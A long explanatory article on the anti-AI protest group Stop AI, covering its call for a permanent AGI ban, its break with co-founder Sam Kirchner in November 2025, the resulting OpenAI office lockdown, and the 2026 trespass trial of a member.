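# Stop AI's break with co-founder Sam Kirchner in November 2025 and what followed

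## Stop AI before the break: its founders, aims and rule of nonviolence

In November 2025 Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, expelled and publicly disavowed its co-founder Sam Kirchner, who had allegedly struck a fellow organiser and renounced nonviolence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its San Francisco staff to stay in their offices after learning of an alleged threat, and Kirchner disappeared. The case drew attention because Stop AI had promised never to turn violent, and because critics had warned that predictions of human extinction could push someone to violence.

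Stop AI began in 2024. Its members want a permanent worldwide ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people can, and on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The group's own papers often use "AGI" for any AI that is smarter than people. Members press for the ban through civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence, and accepting arrest, to make a political demand.

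### Two founders and a split over lawbreaking

Kirchner, who was 27 when he disappeared, has a background in mechanical and electrical engineering and moved to San Francisco from Seattle, according to *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of Stop AI. Before Stop AI existed, he ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI".

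Guido Reichstadter, 45 in 2025, is a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics who protested for other causes before AI. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade. He told Morgan (2026), who profiled the group for UnHerd, that he first worried about very powerful AI in college, and that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the worry concrete. Most accounts name only Kirchner and Reichstadter as founders, but a July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) lists a third, Derek Allen.

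Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and Kirchner's No AGI held a joint protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI US later stressed, in a statement that circulated with WIRED's report on the lockdown, that it had been the main organiser and that the protest had followed the group's rules.

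The two sides give different accounts of the split. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Fortune article. PauseAI US said in its statement that this was because its leaders would not let the two men take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking the exit. Reichstadter's account, as Morgan relays it, does not mention an expulsion. It says that he and Kirchner found they shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow, and that this led to a new group. Others who joined them also thought PauseAI's approach was too genteel for the danger.

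PauseAI US issued its account in the days after the lockdown, when it had good reason to distance itself from Kirchner. But both sides agree on the cause of the quarrel, and that cause fits what Stop AI did next. Whether the founders left or Elmore threw them out, the quarrel was about breaking the law, and neither side describes it as being about violence.

### A ban with no end date

PauseAI asks for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI wants a permanent ban because its members believe nobody could ever meet that condition.

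In a long written proposal, Stop AI called on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones and dissolve the companies devoted to making them. It counted any model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as general-purpose. Governments would also track computer hardware as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. A new federal agency would oversee all this, and only people who believed that an AGI cannot be controlled could serve in it.

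Stop AI proposed to start by destroying every neural network trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly the figure it gives for GPT-4. It then wanted to lower the cap to 10<sup>12</sup> to stay ahead of more efficient training methods. The group seems to have confused total operations with operations per second, since it compared the lower cap to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. An ordinary graphics chip performs more than 10<sup>12</sup> operations in a second. Taken literally, the lower cap would cover nearly every neural network in use, including those unrelated to chatbots. Stop AI accepted the damage a fast phase-out would do, on the ground that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

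### Why members expect extinction

In its proposal, Stop AI argues that once an AI is better at AI research than the best human researcher, it can keep improving its own design until it is far more intelligent than people. Such a system might develop a goal that would lead to human deaths, much as people have wiped out many less intelligent species. The group says no experiment can show that this will never happen, and concludes that nobody should build such a system.

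Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's early organisers, made a more elaborate case in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a forum post that defended and corrected a Stop AI press release. The press release put the chance that AGI would cause extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody can prove AGI safe. Ellen admitted that this was "a reasoning leap", and it is, because the lack of a proof of safety does not by itself show how likely a disaster is. To fill the gap, Ellen argued from evolution. An AGI's code and hardware would vary as they were copied and replaced, and the variants that best secured their own upkeep and production would spread. Machines can use extreme temperatures and chemicals that kill people, so over a long enough time the surviving variants would push the environment toward conditions people cannot live in. On this view, the goals the builders gave the system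 hardly matter, because no control mechanism could catch every such effect.

That claim is about the long run. People in the group agreed on the ban but disagreed about how much time was left. Ellen thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense, while the press release warned that AGI might arrive that year.

Experts disagree far more widely about the odds of doom. Arc reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky puts them at 99.5% and Nate Soares above 95%. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a worldwide ban. Stop AI's July 2025 press release cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, as roughly "fifty fifty" on human survival, and a poll of 2,778 AI researchers as giving a 19% chance of extinction. The 19% is Stop AI's own reading of the poll, and the group's readings deserve some caution, because Ellen complained that a colleague had built an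 earlier range, 14–30%, from two surveys that did not belong together. Other people regard the scenario as close to fantasy.

Some of the group's natural allies also objected. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* praised the protesters but asked them to drop the 99% figure, because supporters of PauseAI would otherwise have to disown it.

Stop AI expressed no such doubts in its banners and chants, which included "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". In a podcast interview in October 2024, Kirchner said that if everyone is going to be dead soon, "your criminal record doesn't matter".

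### What nonviolence meant in practice

The organisers looked to Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent struggle, for their methods. His *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973) catalogues tactics that protesters have used against governments and employers, including sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment".

The last of these closely matches Stop AI's plan for the autumn of 2024. According to Weiss-Blatt, members had already blocked the road outside OpenAI on 12 September and an entrance on 24 September. Ellen wrote in the post that on 21 October they would sit down in front of the gate of OpenAI's office, let the police arrest them, and return to the gate after their release, repeating this until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. In court they would plead the necessity defense, the legal argument that a crime is excused because the defendant committed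 it to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried that plea with mixed results. Ellen thought that if a jury accepted it, the group might be free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors.

The larger theory came from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Stop AI cited the finding that peaceful movements have a very high success rate against tyrannical governments once 3.5% of the population takes part, and that they succeed about twice as often as violent ones. In the United States, 3.5% is around 12 million people. Early in 2025 Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to figures from The Register that Weiss-Blatt repeats. The finding also may not apply to banning a technology, since it concerns the overthrow of governments. The proposal calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, but it adds that the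 3.5% figure is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest. It cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, as proof that such tactics can win policy demands, and credits the group's roadblocks and barricades with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK with far less than 1% of the population taking part.

Stop AI wrote in the proposal, "We will never turn violent," and promised to condemn anyone who did. Kirchner said publicly many times that he was committed to nonviolence, and friends and allies have said they believed him. Ellen wrote that the group refused to work with activists who did not plan to stay nonviolent. The rule also covered talk of violence. Some months before April 2026, a newcomer to the group's public forum, who later became the suspect in an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned.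 Goldman reports that, by Stop AI's account, the answer was a firm yes.

In the proposal, Stop AI defended the rule mostly on practical grounds, arguing that violence will not work and that nonviolence has a better record. It conceded in the same passage that peaceful disobedience might also fail. A member who believed extinction was close and then lost faith in peaceful protest would find little reason in that argument to remain nonviolent. In later statements, Stop AI has relied more on principle, saying that it wishes no harm on anyone, including AI developers.

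Members' language was also rougher than their conduct, including in two incidents that involved no physical harm. In a September 2024 post that Weiss-Blatt has republished, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution in proportion to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker with a role in Anthropic's governance a "fucking murderer", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

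PauseAI's code would have ruled out nearly all of this. It counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to chain doors, barricade gates or trespass. PauseAI US has its volunteers sign a pledge to remain nonviolent and obey the law. At each protest, its organisers check the signs and reject some, such as those that show blood, and they assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. Both organisations called themselves nonviolent, and by the ordinary meaning of the word both were, but Stop AI used lawbreaking as its method, while PauseAI considered it a danger in itself.

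### The blocked doors and the subpoena

Stop AI's best-known action took place on 22 February 2025 at OpenAI's offices on Third Street in San Francisco. The fullest official account is *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, a press release the San Francisco District Attorney issued after the conviction of one protester, Wynd Kaufmyn. Protesters padlocked a chain across the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Police told the group that it was on private property and could continue if it moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, officers cited them, and the chain was removed with bolt cutters.

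This is the winning side's summary of a trial, but the press reports don't contradict its outline. It is less clear who was arrested. Reporters counted three people, and the people Weiss-Blatt names include Reichstadter and Allen but not Kirchner. Yet Kirchner later had a court hearing over what the press described as a February arrest for blocking OpenAI's doors. He was in any case a defendant in the wider prosecution, which also covered the 2024 blockades.

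Reichstadter's next protest was a fast. On 1 September 2025 he sat down outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, another leading AI company, and began to live on water, vitamins and electrolytes alone. He demanded that the company stop its work and help to halt the race for AGI, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025) reported two weeks into the strike. He ended it after 30 days, by Morgan's account. News reports often linked the strike to Stop AI, but Reichstadter told Morgan that he had left the group in August amid internal disputes. (Stop AI has since said that it removed him.)

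The criminal case then led to the group's most public moment. On 3 November 2025, Altman had just sat down on stage at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco to talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man in the second row vaulted onto the stage and announced that he had a subpoena. *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr* (Simon and Council, 2025) reports that the host, Manny Yekutiel, stepped in front of the man, took the paper and passed it over Altman's shoulder to a security official while the audience booed. Altman never touched it, but under California's rules a person who refuses court papers can still count as served.

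Stop AI claimed credit overnight and called the man "our public defender". The next day, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, confirmed that he was one of its investigators. It said that Altman was a potential witness and that the investigator had served the subpoena lawfully, after several failed attempts at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. Many people took the scene for a stunt, but the subpoena was an ordinary step in a criminal defence, though served theatrically. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* interpreted it as requiring Altman to appear in court.

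Stop AI's members saw a trial as the point of getting arrested, and they looked forward to putting the danger of extinction before "a jury of normal people". They described their blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". The group invited reporters to the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. on 21 November to hear from Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn before their trial.

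## The November 2025 expulsion, disavowal and OpenAI lockdown

Reichstadter and Kaufmyn spoke to reporters at the courthouse that morning without Kirchner. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that he also missed the hearing that followed, and that Judge Maria E. Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. By the afternoon OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices.

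Nearly everything known about the days before the expulsion comes from people who were quarrelling with Kirchner. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, Stop AI's newly elected leader, who goes by "Yakko", described that week to The Atlantic about two weeks later. Stop AI had already given a shorter account in its disavowal of 22 November, a public statement that rejected Kirchner's actions and announced his expulsion. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the statement and WIRED's report on the lockdown. Kirchner has not given his side, and The Atlantic could not reach him.

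| Date (November 2025) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 16 | Kirchner quarrels with others at a planning meeting. That evening he allegedly punches Hall, who has refused him money. | Hall and Kaufmyn, in The Atlantic |
| Monday 17 | Kirchner apologises but allegedly renounces nonviolence. Members call the police. | Hall and Kaufmyn, in The Atlantic |
| Thursday 20, evening | Stop AI has its last known contact with Kirchner. | Disavowal, in Jacobine |
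| Friday 21, before 4 a.m. | Kirchner posts that he is no longer part of Stop AI. | The Atlantic |
| Friday 21, morning | Kirchner misses his hearing, and the judge issues a bench warrant that day. | KQED |
| Friday 21, morning | Members find his home unlocked and empty. | Disavowal, in Jacobine |
| Friday 21, just before 11 a.m. | Police receive a 911 call about alleged threats near OpenAI's offices. | WIRED |
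| Friday 21, afternoon | OpenAI tells staff to stay inside. | WIRED |
| Saturday 22 | Stop AI publishes the disavowal and names Kirchner. | KQED |

### The quarrel and the alleged assault

The members met on the Sunday to plan a demonstration. Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of some messaging and became so upset, Kaufmyn and Hall said, that the meeting fell apart. He left, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. Remmelt Ellen, who advised Stop AI, wrote in a thread quoted under Jacobine's post that a few organisers had "a stern chat" with Kirchner before the meeting, and that people then agreed he should move out of his early influential role.

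That evening, by Hall's account, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to the group's funds. Hall said he refused because Kirchner's demeanour made him worry about what Kirchner would spend the money on, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this. She went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion, and Hall later showed The Atlantic's reporter his discharge form.

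The form and Kaufmyn's account are good evidence that Hall sought treatment, but not of who hit him. Stop AI said that when members met Kirchner afterwards, he "accepted responsibility" and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Ellen also wrote that Kirchner had hit the group's leader and apologised. Both accounts of an admission come from people in or close to the group, and there is no known report that Kirchner made the public acknowledgement.

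Stop AI and Hall differ slightly on when he admitted it. Stop AI placed the meeting "later in the day of the assault", while Hall described an apologetic Kirchner on the Monday morning. There may have been two conversations, or the group may have confused the days in a statement it wrote in a hurry.

The most quoted line of the affair comes from the Monday conversation. Hall said that Kirchner seemed conflicted, was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and no longer thought nonviolence was working. He quoted Kirchner as saying "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me", but said only that he believed this was the exact wording. Even if it was, Kirchner was giving up a principle without threatening anyone. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, a retelling of The Atlantic's report, left out Hall's caution and put the line among Kirchner's "final words"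 to him. That makes it sound like a parting declaration, although the group stayed in touch with Kirchner for three more days.

Members called the San Francisco police on the Monday to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do. Nothing came of the call, according to Hall and Kaufmyn. The group handled the matter privately for the next few days, and Ellen wrote that the organisers checked in with Kirchner every day.

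Accounts differ on what the dispute was about, depending on which part of the week they describe. In the disavowal, Stop AI mentioned only the refused money. Hall and Kaufmyn began their accounts with the wording of the messages. Goldman writes of an alleged assault "during an internal dispute", which merges the meeting with the confrontation that evening. Kahan (2026), *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, stresses Kirchner's growing frustration with the pace of the nonviolent struggle. These versions can all be true. In Hall's account, a quarrel about messages led to a demand for money, and the doubts about nonviolence came out the next morning.

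It is harder to say when Kirchner stopped being a member, because Stop AI gave no date for the expulsion. His post on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI", would fit either an expulsion earlier in the week or a decision to leave, as would KQED's statement that he had "recently separated from the group". KQED also wrote that he "has since" posted this, as though he were answering the disavowal, but he posted it more than a day before the disavowal appeared.

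### The lockdown

After Kirchner failed to appear in court, members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone behind and taken his bicycle. The members called the police again and warned AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he could be dangerous. Until then they had told only the police, apparently because they were still talking to him.

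WIRED drew its account of the police activity from Citizen, an app that tracks emergency calls. Just before 11 a.m., police received a 911 call about a man who was allegedly making threats and intended to harm others at 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. The app also archived a police scanner recording in which a speaker named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to target other OpenAI locations. Scanner recordings like this contain early reports that police pass on before anyone has checked them.

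A member of OpenAI's internal communications team named a man from Stop AI on Slack and wrote that he "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had previously been at the company's San Francisco sites. The team posted three pictures of him. Staff were told to stay inside, remove their badges when leaving the building, and avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

Later, a senior member of the global security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity", and called the situation ongoing and the precautions "measured". WIRED did not report any sighting of the man near the building. The company seems to have been acting on information about what someone might do, and its security staff told employees this while the restrictions were in force.

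Early headlines were less careful and suggested that Kirchner had sent OpenAI a message. WIRED wrote that the company had "purportedly received a threat from" him, and Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, wrote that it had allegedly received one from "an anti-AI diehard". The Slack post, as WIRED quoted it, mentions no such message. It begins "Our information indicates", and that information could have come from the police or from Stop AI itself, since both had reason to alert the company that day. According to Kahan, Kirchner's fellow activists warned the police, and the lockdown followed.

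OpenAI gave WIRED no statement before publication, and neither the police nor the man immediately replied. WIRED did not name him but quoted remarks he had made as an organiser in an old Stop AI press release, so people who followed the group could probably guess who he was. Stop AI confirmed his identity the next day.

### What Stop AI said in the disavowal

The group first restated its commitment to nonviolence, then said that Kirchner had "betrayed our core values" by assaulting a member who refused him access to funds. It presented the assault as fact and did not name the victim. It disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said it wished nobody harm.

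Stop AI then said its members had kept Kirchner from the money, told the police about the possible danger to AI developers, and expelled him. They had also taken steps to notify security staff at the major American companies, and were publishing the statement to reach anyone else who might be affected. The aim of warning others helps explain why a small group would name its co-founder within a day of losing track of him. The statement also fulfilled Stop AI's old promise to condemn any member who turned violent.

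Stop AI wrote that Kirchner's "volatile, erratic behavior" and his statements renouncing nonviolence made the victim, Hall, fear "that he might procure a weapon" and use it against employees of AI companies. The statement treats Kirchner's request for the group's money separately and does not say that he wanted it to buy a weapon. Hall did not say so to The Atlantic either.

The group said it did not know where Kirchner was or what he intended, and that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued". Members had not believed that he posed an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one.

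This seems inconsistent with the warning, in the same statement, that he might be a danger to himself or others. The order of events explains most of the inconsistency. The reassuring sentences describe what members thought up to Thursday evening, when they could still reach him, and the alarm began on Friday, when his home was found empty. But they had been worried enough to call the police on Monday, so they cannot have thought the risk negligible even then.

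Stop AI ended its statement by telling Kirchner directly that members cared about him and asking him to let them know he was okay. It added that, as far as the group knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". The statement's last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

### Criticism of the wording

In the sharpest objection under Jacobine's post, a commenter named Jason called the final slogan "really inappropriate" because Stop AI had written it while hundreds of people were anxious that the group's co-founder might hurt them, possibly with a weapon. The slogan may have been a dig at PauseAI, whose demand for a temporary halt Stop AI rejects, but OpenAI employees who had just been told to hide their company badges were unlikely to read it that way.

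Jason also questioned the line about not having crossed a point of no return. Whatever Stop AI meant by it, he wrote, Kirchner's "time working on AI issues in any capacity has to be over". Another commenter, dirk, replied that the group presumably meant Kirchner had not harmed anyone in real life. That cannot be quite right, since Stop AI had said a few paragraphs earlier that he had assaulted a member. Stop AI more likely meant that, as far as it knew, he had not attacked anyone at an AI company or done anything on that scale.

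The line makes sense as a message to a missing man whom the writers hoped to talk out of something worse. But Stop AI put it in a public notice to his possible targets, who wanted to know whether the group was finished with him, and the appeal left that open. On 6 December Jacobine replied to Jason that a permanent end to Kirchner's work on AI did not seem to be Stop AI's position. Kaufmyn's later words suggest the same. At a press conference in 2026, she turned to the livestream camera and asked Kirchner to get in touch, saying that "we can all learn from our past mistakes and go forward in unity", as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported.

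Ellen, by contrast, objected that the organisers should have treated Kirchner with more care, as someone in need of help. By Ellen's account, they received advice to change the statement before releasing it but did not follow it. Tobias Häberli, who quoted Ellen's thread on the forum, thought the statement "maybe fine in isolation" but hoped that Stop AI would think hard about its own part in what had happened.

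These complaints conflict, because a statement gentle enough for Ellen would have alarmed Jason even more. Stop AI was trying to warn strangers and coax back a friend in one statement, though it could have published two. The slogan is harder to excuse because it helped with neither task.

### Did Kirchner threaten to kill anyone?

Stop AI and the police bulletin disagree about whether Kirchner made a specific threat. In early December, The San Francisco Standard reported that police were still searching for him and warning that he could be armed and dangerous. According to the passage Techdirt quotes, people who called the police on 21 November said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Futurism repeats The Atlantic's description of a similar warning, in which callers had told police that Kirchner specifically threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill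 people at OpenAI. A day after those calls, Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat.

The Atlantic attributes a series of 911 calls to Kirchner's fellow activists. If the callers who spoke of murder were among them, some members told the police something different from what the group told the public. But those callers may have had no part in writing the group's statement, or a dispatcher's summary may have turned a member's fear of what Kirchner might do into a threat. Kahan gave a milder version of the warning, that Kirchner might take violent action.

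Stop AI had promised never to turn violent, so it had reason to play down any threat by its co-founder. The 911 callers, worried about a missing man, may have described the danger in the strongest terms so that officers would act, especially if an earlier call had led to nothing. None of these reports cites a message, recording or post in which Kirchner threatens to kill. The bulletin is therefore good evidence that callers alleged a threat, but much weaker evidence that he made one.

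The claims about weapons are even weaker, as nobody has reported evidence that he bought any. According to the scanner recording, he "may have" bought some. According to the calls that The Atlantic described, he had threatened to buy them, which would suggest that he had none yet. Police warned that he could be armed, but Futurism's headline presented this as a warning that he was armed. Until at least Thursday evening, Stop AI believed that he had no weapon and could not get one.

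### The search and the open warrant

Kirchner's friends told The Atlantic that they were looking for him every day. Hall, the man he had allegedly punched, was also searching, and in December he described a gruelling search to the news site SFGATE, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. John Sherman, a podcaster who had interviewed Kirchner in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent.

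There is no public evidence that Kirchner left to escape the police, though some reports have described him as a fugitive. Futurism wrote that he was "on the run and hiding from police", and Gazetteer SF wrote that he vanished after the police had warned about him. In fact, members found his home empty on the morning of 21 November, and that discovery led to the police alert. He may have learned since then that officers were looking for him.

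The judge issued the bench warrant because Kirchner missed a hearing on misdemeanour charges, including trespassing, over the blockades of OpenAI. The warrant was not for hitting Hall or threatening anyone, and the press reports on his disappearance mention no charge for either. In early December KQED still listed him with Reichstadter and Kaufmyn as a defendant awaiting trial.

When Gazetteer SF asked about Kirchner in 2026, no one in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. In July 2026, Kahan reported that Kirchner was still missing.

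## Stop AI since the break: leadership, commitments and the blockade trial

Stop AI's members elected Hall as their leader on 28 October 2025, less than three weeks before the quarrel with Kirchner. The Atlantic reported that Hall's desire for a less frightening message was one cause of the break. Morgan also writes that Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the group's retreat from its more radical message.

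### From one leader to five

Hall was sole leader only briefly. A few days after the lockdown, Levy (2025) called him the "interim leader" in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a report for the San Francisco radio station KALW. By late February 2026 Kaufmyn was on what Morgan calls a leadership council, and in April Goldman described Valerie Sizemore, who also handles the group's press, as one of five co-leaders. These five are probably the council.

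If so, the group gave up having a single leader within three months of the break. Nobody has publicly explained how it chose the five, whether Hall is one of them, or whether Kirchner's conduct prompted the change. Stop AI had been an informal group, mostly people who had once lived together in a West Oakland house, according to KQED. A council makes it harder for one person to dominate such a group, but that may not be why Stop AI set one up.

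### Is Reichstadter still a member?

Reichstadter's position is even less clear. He told Morgan that he left in August 2025, yet when Stop AI invited reporters to the courthouse that November, it described him, Kirchner and Kaufmyn as "three members of the group". In February 2026 Morgan wrote that Reichstadter was working independently and recruiting people himself, while keeping some ties to the group. On 14 April Stop AI announced that it had removed both founders in 2025. Reichstadter then spoke at the group's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn was due in court for her trial, and Gazetteer SF called him the best-known activist "currently affiliated with Stop AI".

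Leaving and being removed could both describe the same dispute. The November invitation is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but it concerned blockades the three had carried out together, and its writer may have used "members" loosely. The April announcement came four days after the attack on Altman's home, when Stop AI had good reason to distance its current leaders from both founders. The reporter chose the phrase "currently affiliated" and could have inferred the affiliation from seeing Reichstadter at the microphone.

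Reichstadter most likely had no formal role in Stop AI after 2025 but kept working with people who did. If so, his hunger strike and later arrest were part of his own activism, although news reports usually attributed them to the group.

### A broader message

In an interview that Morgan quotes, Hall told The Daily Californian, a student newspaper, that he felt obliged to warn people, but that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group had begun to treat doubts about AI as a big-tent issue that also included autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and job losses. "We don't want the message to be all doom," she said.

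This suited Kaufmyn's politics. She said the trouble with AI is that "we have corporations running the world", and described her work in Stop AI as anti-establishment and anti-fascist. She taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and met the two founders at a protest in support of Palestine.

The change was mostly in emphasis. Stop AI's proposal from before the break already listed mass job loss alongside extinction as a reason for a ban, and its members kept predicting extinction afterward. On 21 November 2025, when Hall was already in charge, Kaufmyn told reporters there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit, Evitable, is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads".

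Kaufmyn's list of dangers had grown by August 2026, when she spoke to the news programme Democracy Now! from jail. In the interview, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she blames AI for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides, mass shootings and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza, and warns that future systems "may kill all of us". The longer list gives more people a reason to join, but it seems unlikely to frighten them less.

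The group's tone toward AI workers changed more. A little over a year before Stop AI's last public event of 2025, Reichstadter had written about AGI developers and bullets. The group held that event, "A Vigil for Humanity", outside San Francisco City Hall. In a video that Morgan describes, members hold lanterns while a speaker explains the risk of extinction and then leads a prayer for the protection of every human life. The prayer included AI company staff, with whom the group deeply disagreed, because "their lives are sacred and important too".

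Kaufmyn also told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement known for disruptive protest, were mentoring Stop AI. Extinction Rebellion practises what it calls "regenerative culture", in which activists look after one another to try to build healthy relationships. Stop AI was trying to understand what had happened with Kirchner and how to prevent a repeat, and the mentoring partly addresses Ellen's complaint that organisers should have treated him with more care. Extinction Rebellion's members also break the law, so the mentoring does not signal a retreat from civil disobedience.

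### Promises and rules

Since the break, Stop AI has mostly offered statements of belief. It says on its website that "non-violent resistance is the only answer", and in April 2026 the group said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Because that commitment covers statements, outsiders can judge what the leaders say against it, and a post like Reichstadter's would now clearly breach it.

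The ban on discussing violence in the public forum is closer to an enforceable rule. Stop AI says that the future suspect in the Altman attack stopped posting after learning of the ban. This account reflects well on the group, but it is specific enough that other people on the forum could contradict it.

PauseAI US goes further: it uses a signed pledge and inspects protest signs. Reports on Stop AI describe nothing similar, nor any procedure for deciding who controls the money or what to do when a member gives up on nonviolence. The organisers seem to have improvised in November 2025. The council and the mentoring may have produced something firmer since then, but Kaufmyn spoke to Morgan about building a culture and did not describe any new rules.

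### Three defendants and a moving trial date

The court had scheduled a joint trial for Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn to begin on 21 November 2025. After Kirchner failed to appear, it moved the date to 5 December. Altman's lawyers had asked the court to throw out the subpoena served on him on stage, and Judge Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial.

On 3 December Reichstadter announced on X that he would continue to protest at OpenAI. A judge had ordered him to stay away from the premises after an earlier arrest. The next day police arrested him there, and the county jail was still holding him without bond on 5 December, when KQED checked its records. By then the court had postponed the trial again, to 29 January.

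That month a judge also quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn later said her side hoped to reissue it, but there is no report that Altman testified.

The trial did not start in January either, and Reichstadter was still waiting for it in late February. When the case reached a jury in 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. Kirchner was missing, and reports of the trial do not explain why prosecutors tried Kaufmyn without Reichstadter, who stood beside her on the steps of City Hall that morning. Kaufmyn said the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear, which left little time to attract publicity. About 20 supporters came, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

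### The necessity defense

The defendants readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors, according to KQED. An acquittal therefore depended largely on the necessity defense, which Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defense and less if not.

California's standard jury instruction on the necessity defense requires the defendant to show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also show that she believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person in her position would have believed the same, and that she did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A judge can decline to put the defense to the jury if too little evidence supports it.

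Kaufmyn's sincerity was never much in doubt, but the other conditions were harder to meet. She estimated that extinction was one to three years away, which is distant for an emergency. The police had offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away on the sidewalk. KQED reports that the blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it is difficult to argue that chaining the door delayed any dangerous research.

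Stuart Russell, an eminent computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI, testified as an expert for the defence. Kaufmyn said afterwards that, given his testimony, she was surprised the jury had found her guilty on every count. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said.

It is uncertain whether the jurors formally considered necessity. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that they were not persuaded that the fear of AI justified breaking the law. That suggests they did consider it, as does Russell's appearance, since expertise in AI would have had little bearing on the use of a padlock. But the prosecution's announcement does not mention the defense, and ynet may have been describing a guilty verdict in its own words.

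Stop AI did not get the acquittal that Ellen had hoped would leave its members free to keep blocking doors. The trial also did not show what "a jury of normal people" thought about extinction, because a juror could have believed everything Russell said and still decided that chaining a closed office did nothing to prevent it.

### The verdict and the sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on 9 June 2026. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists four counts: unlawful assembly, failing to leave the scene of a riot, interfering with OpenAI's business, and trespassing to do so. The prosecution's own summary describes protesters sitting in front of a door. The riot count sounds worse than that because the law behind it also applies to people who stay at an unlawful assembly after an order to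 leave.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters "can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest, which is well supported, since officers had told the group exactly where it could continue. Her claim about danger has less support, because in its account of the evidence her office did not identify anyone the sit-in put at risk.

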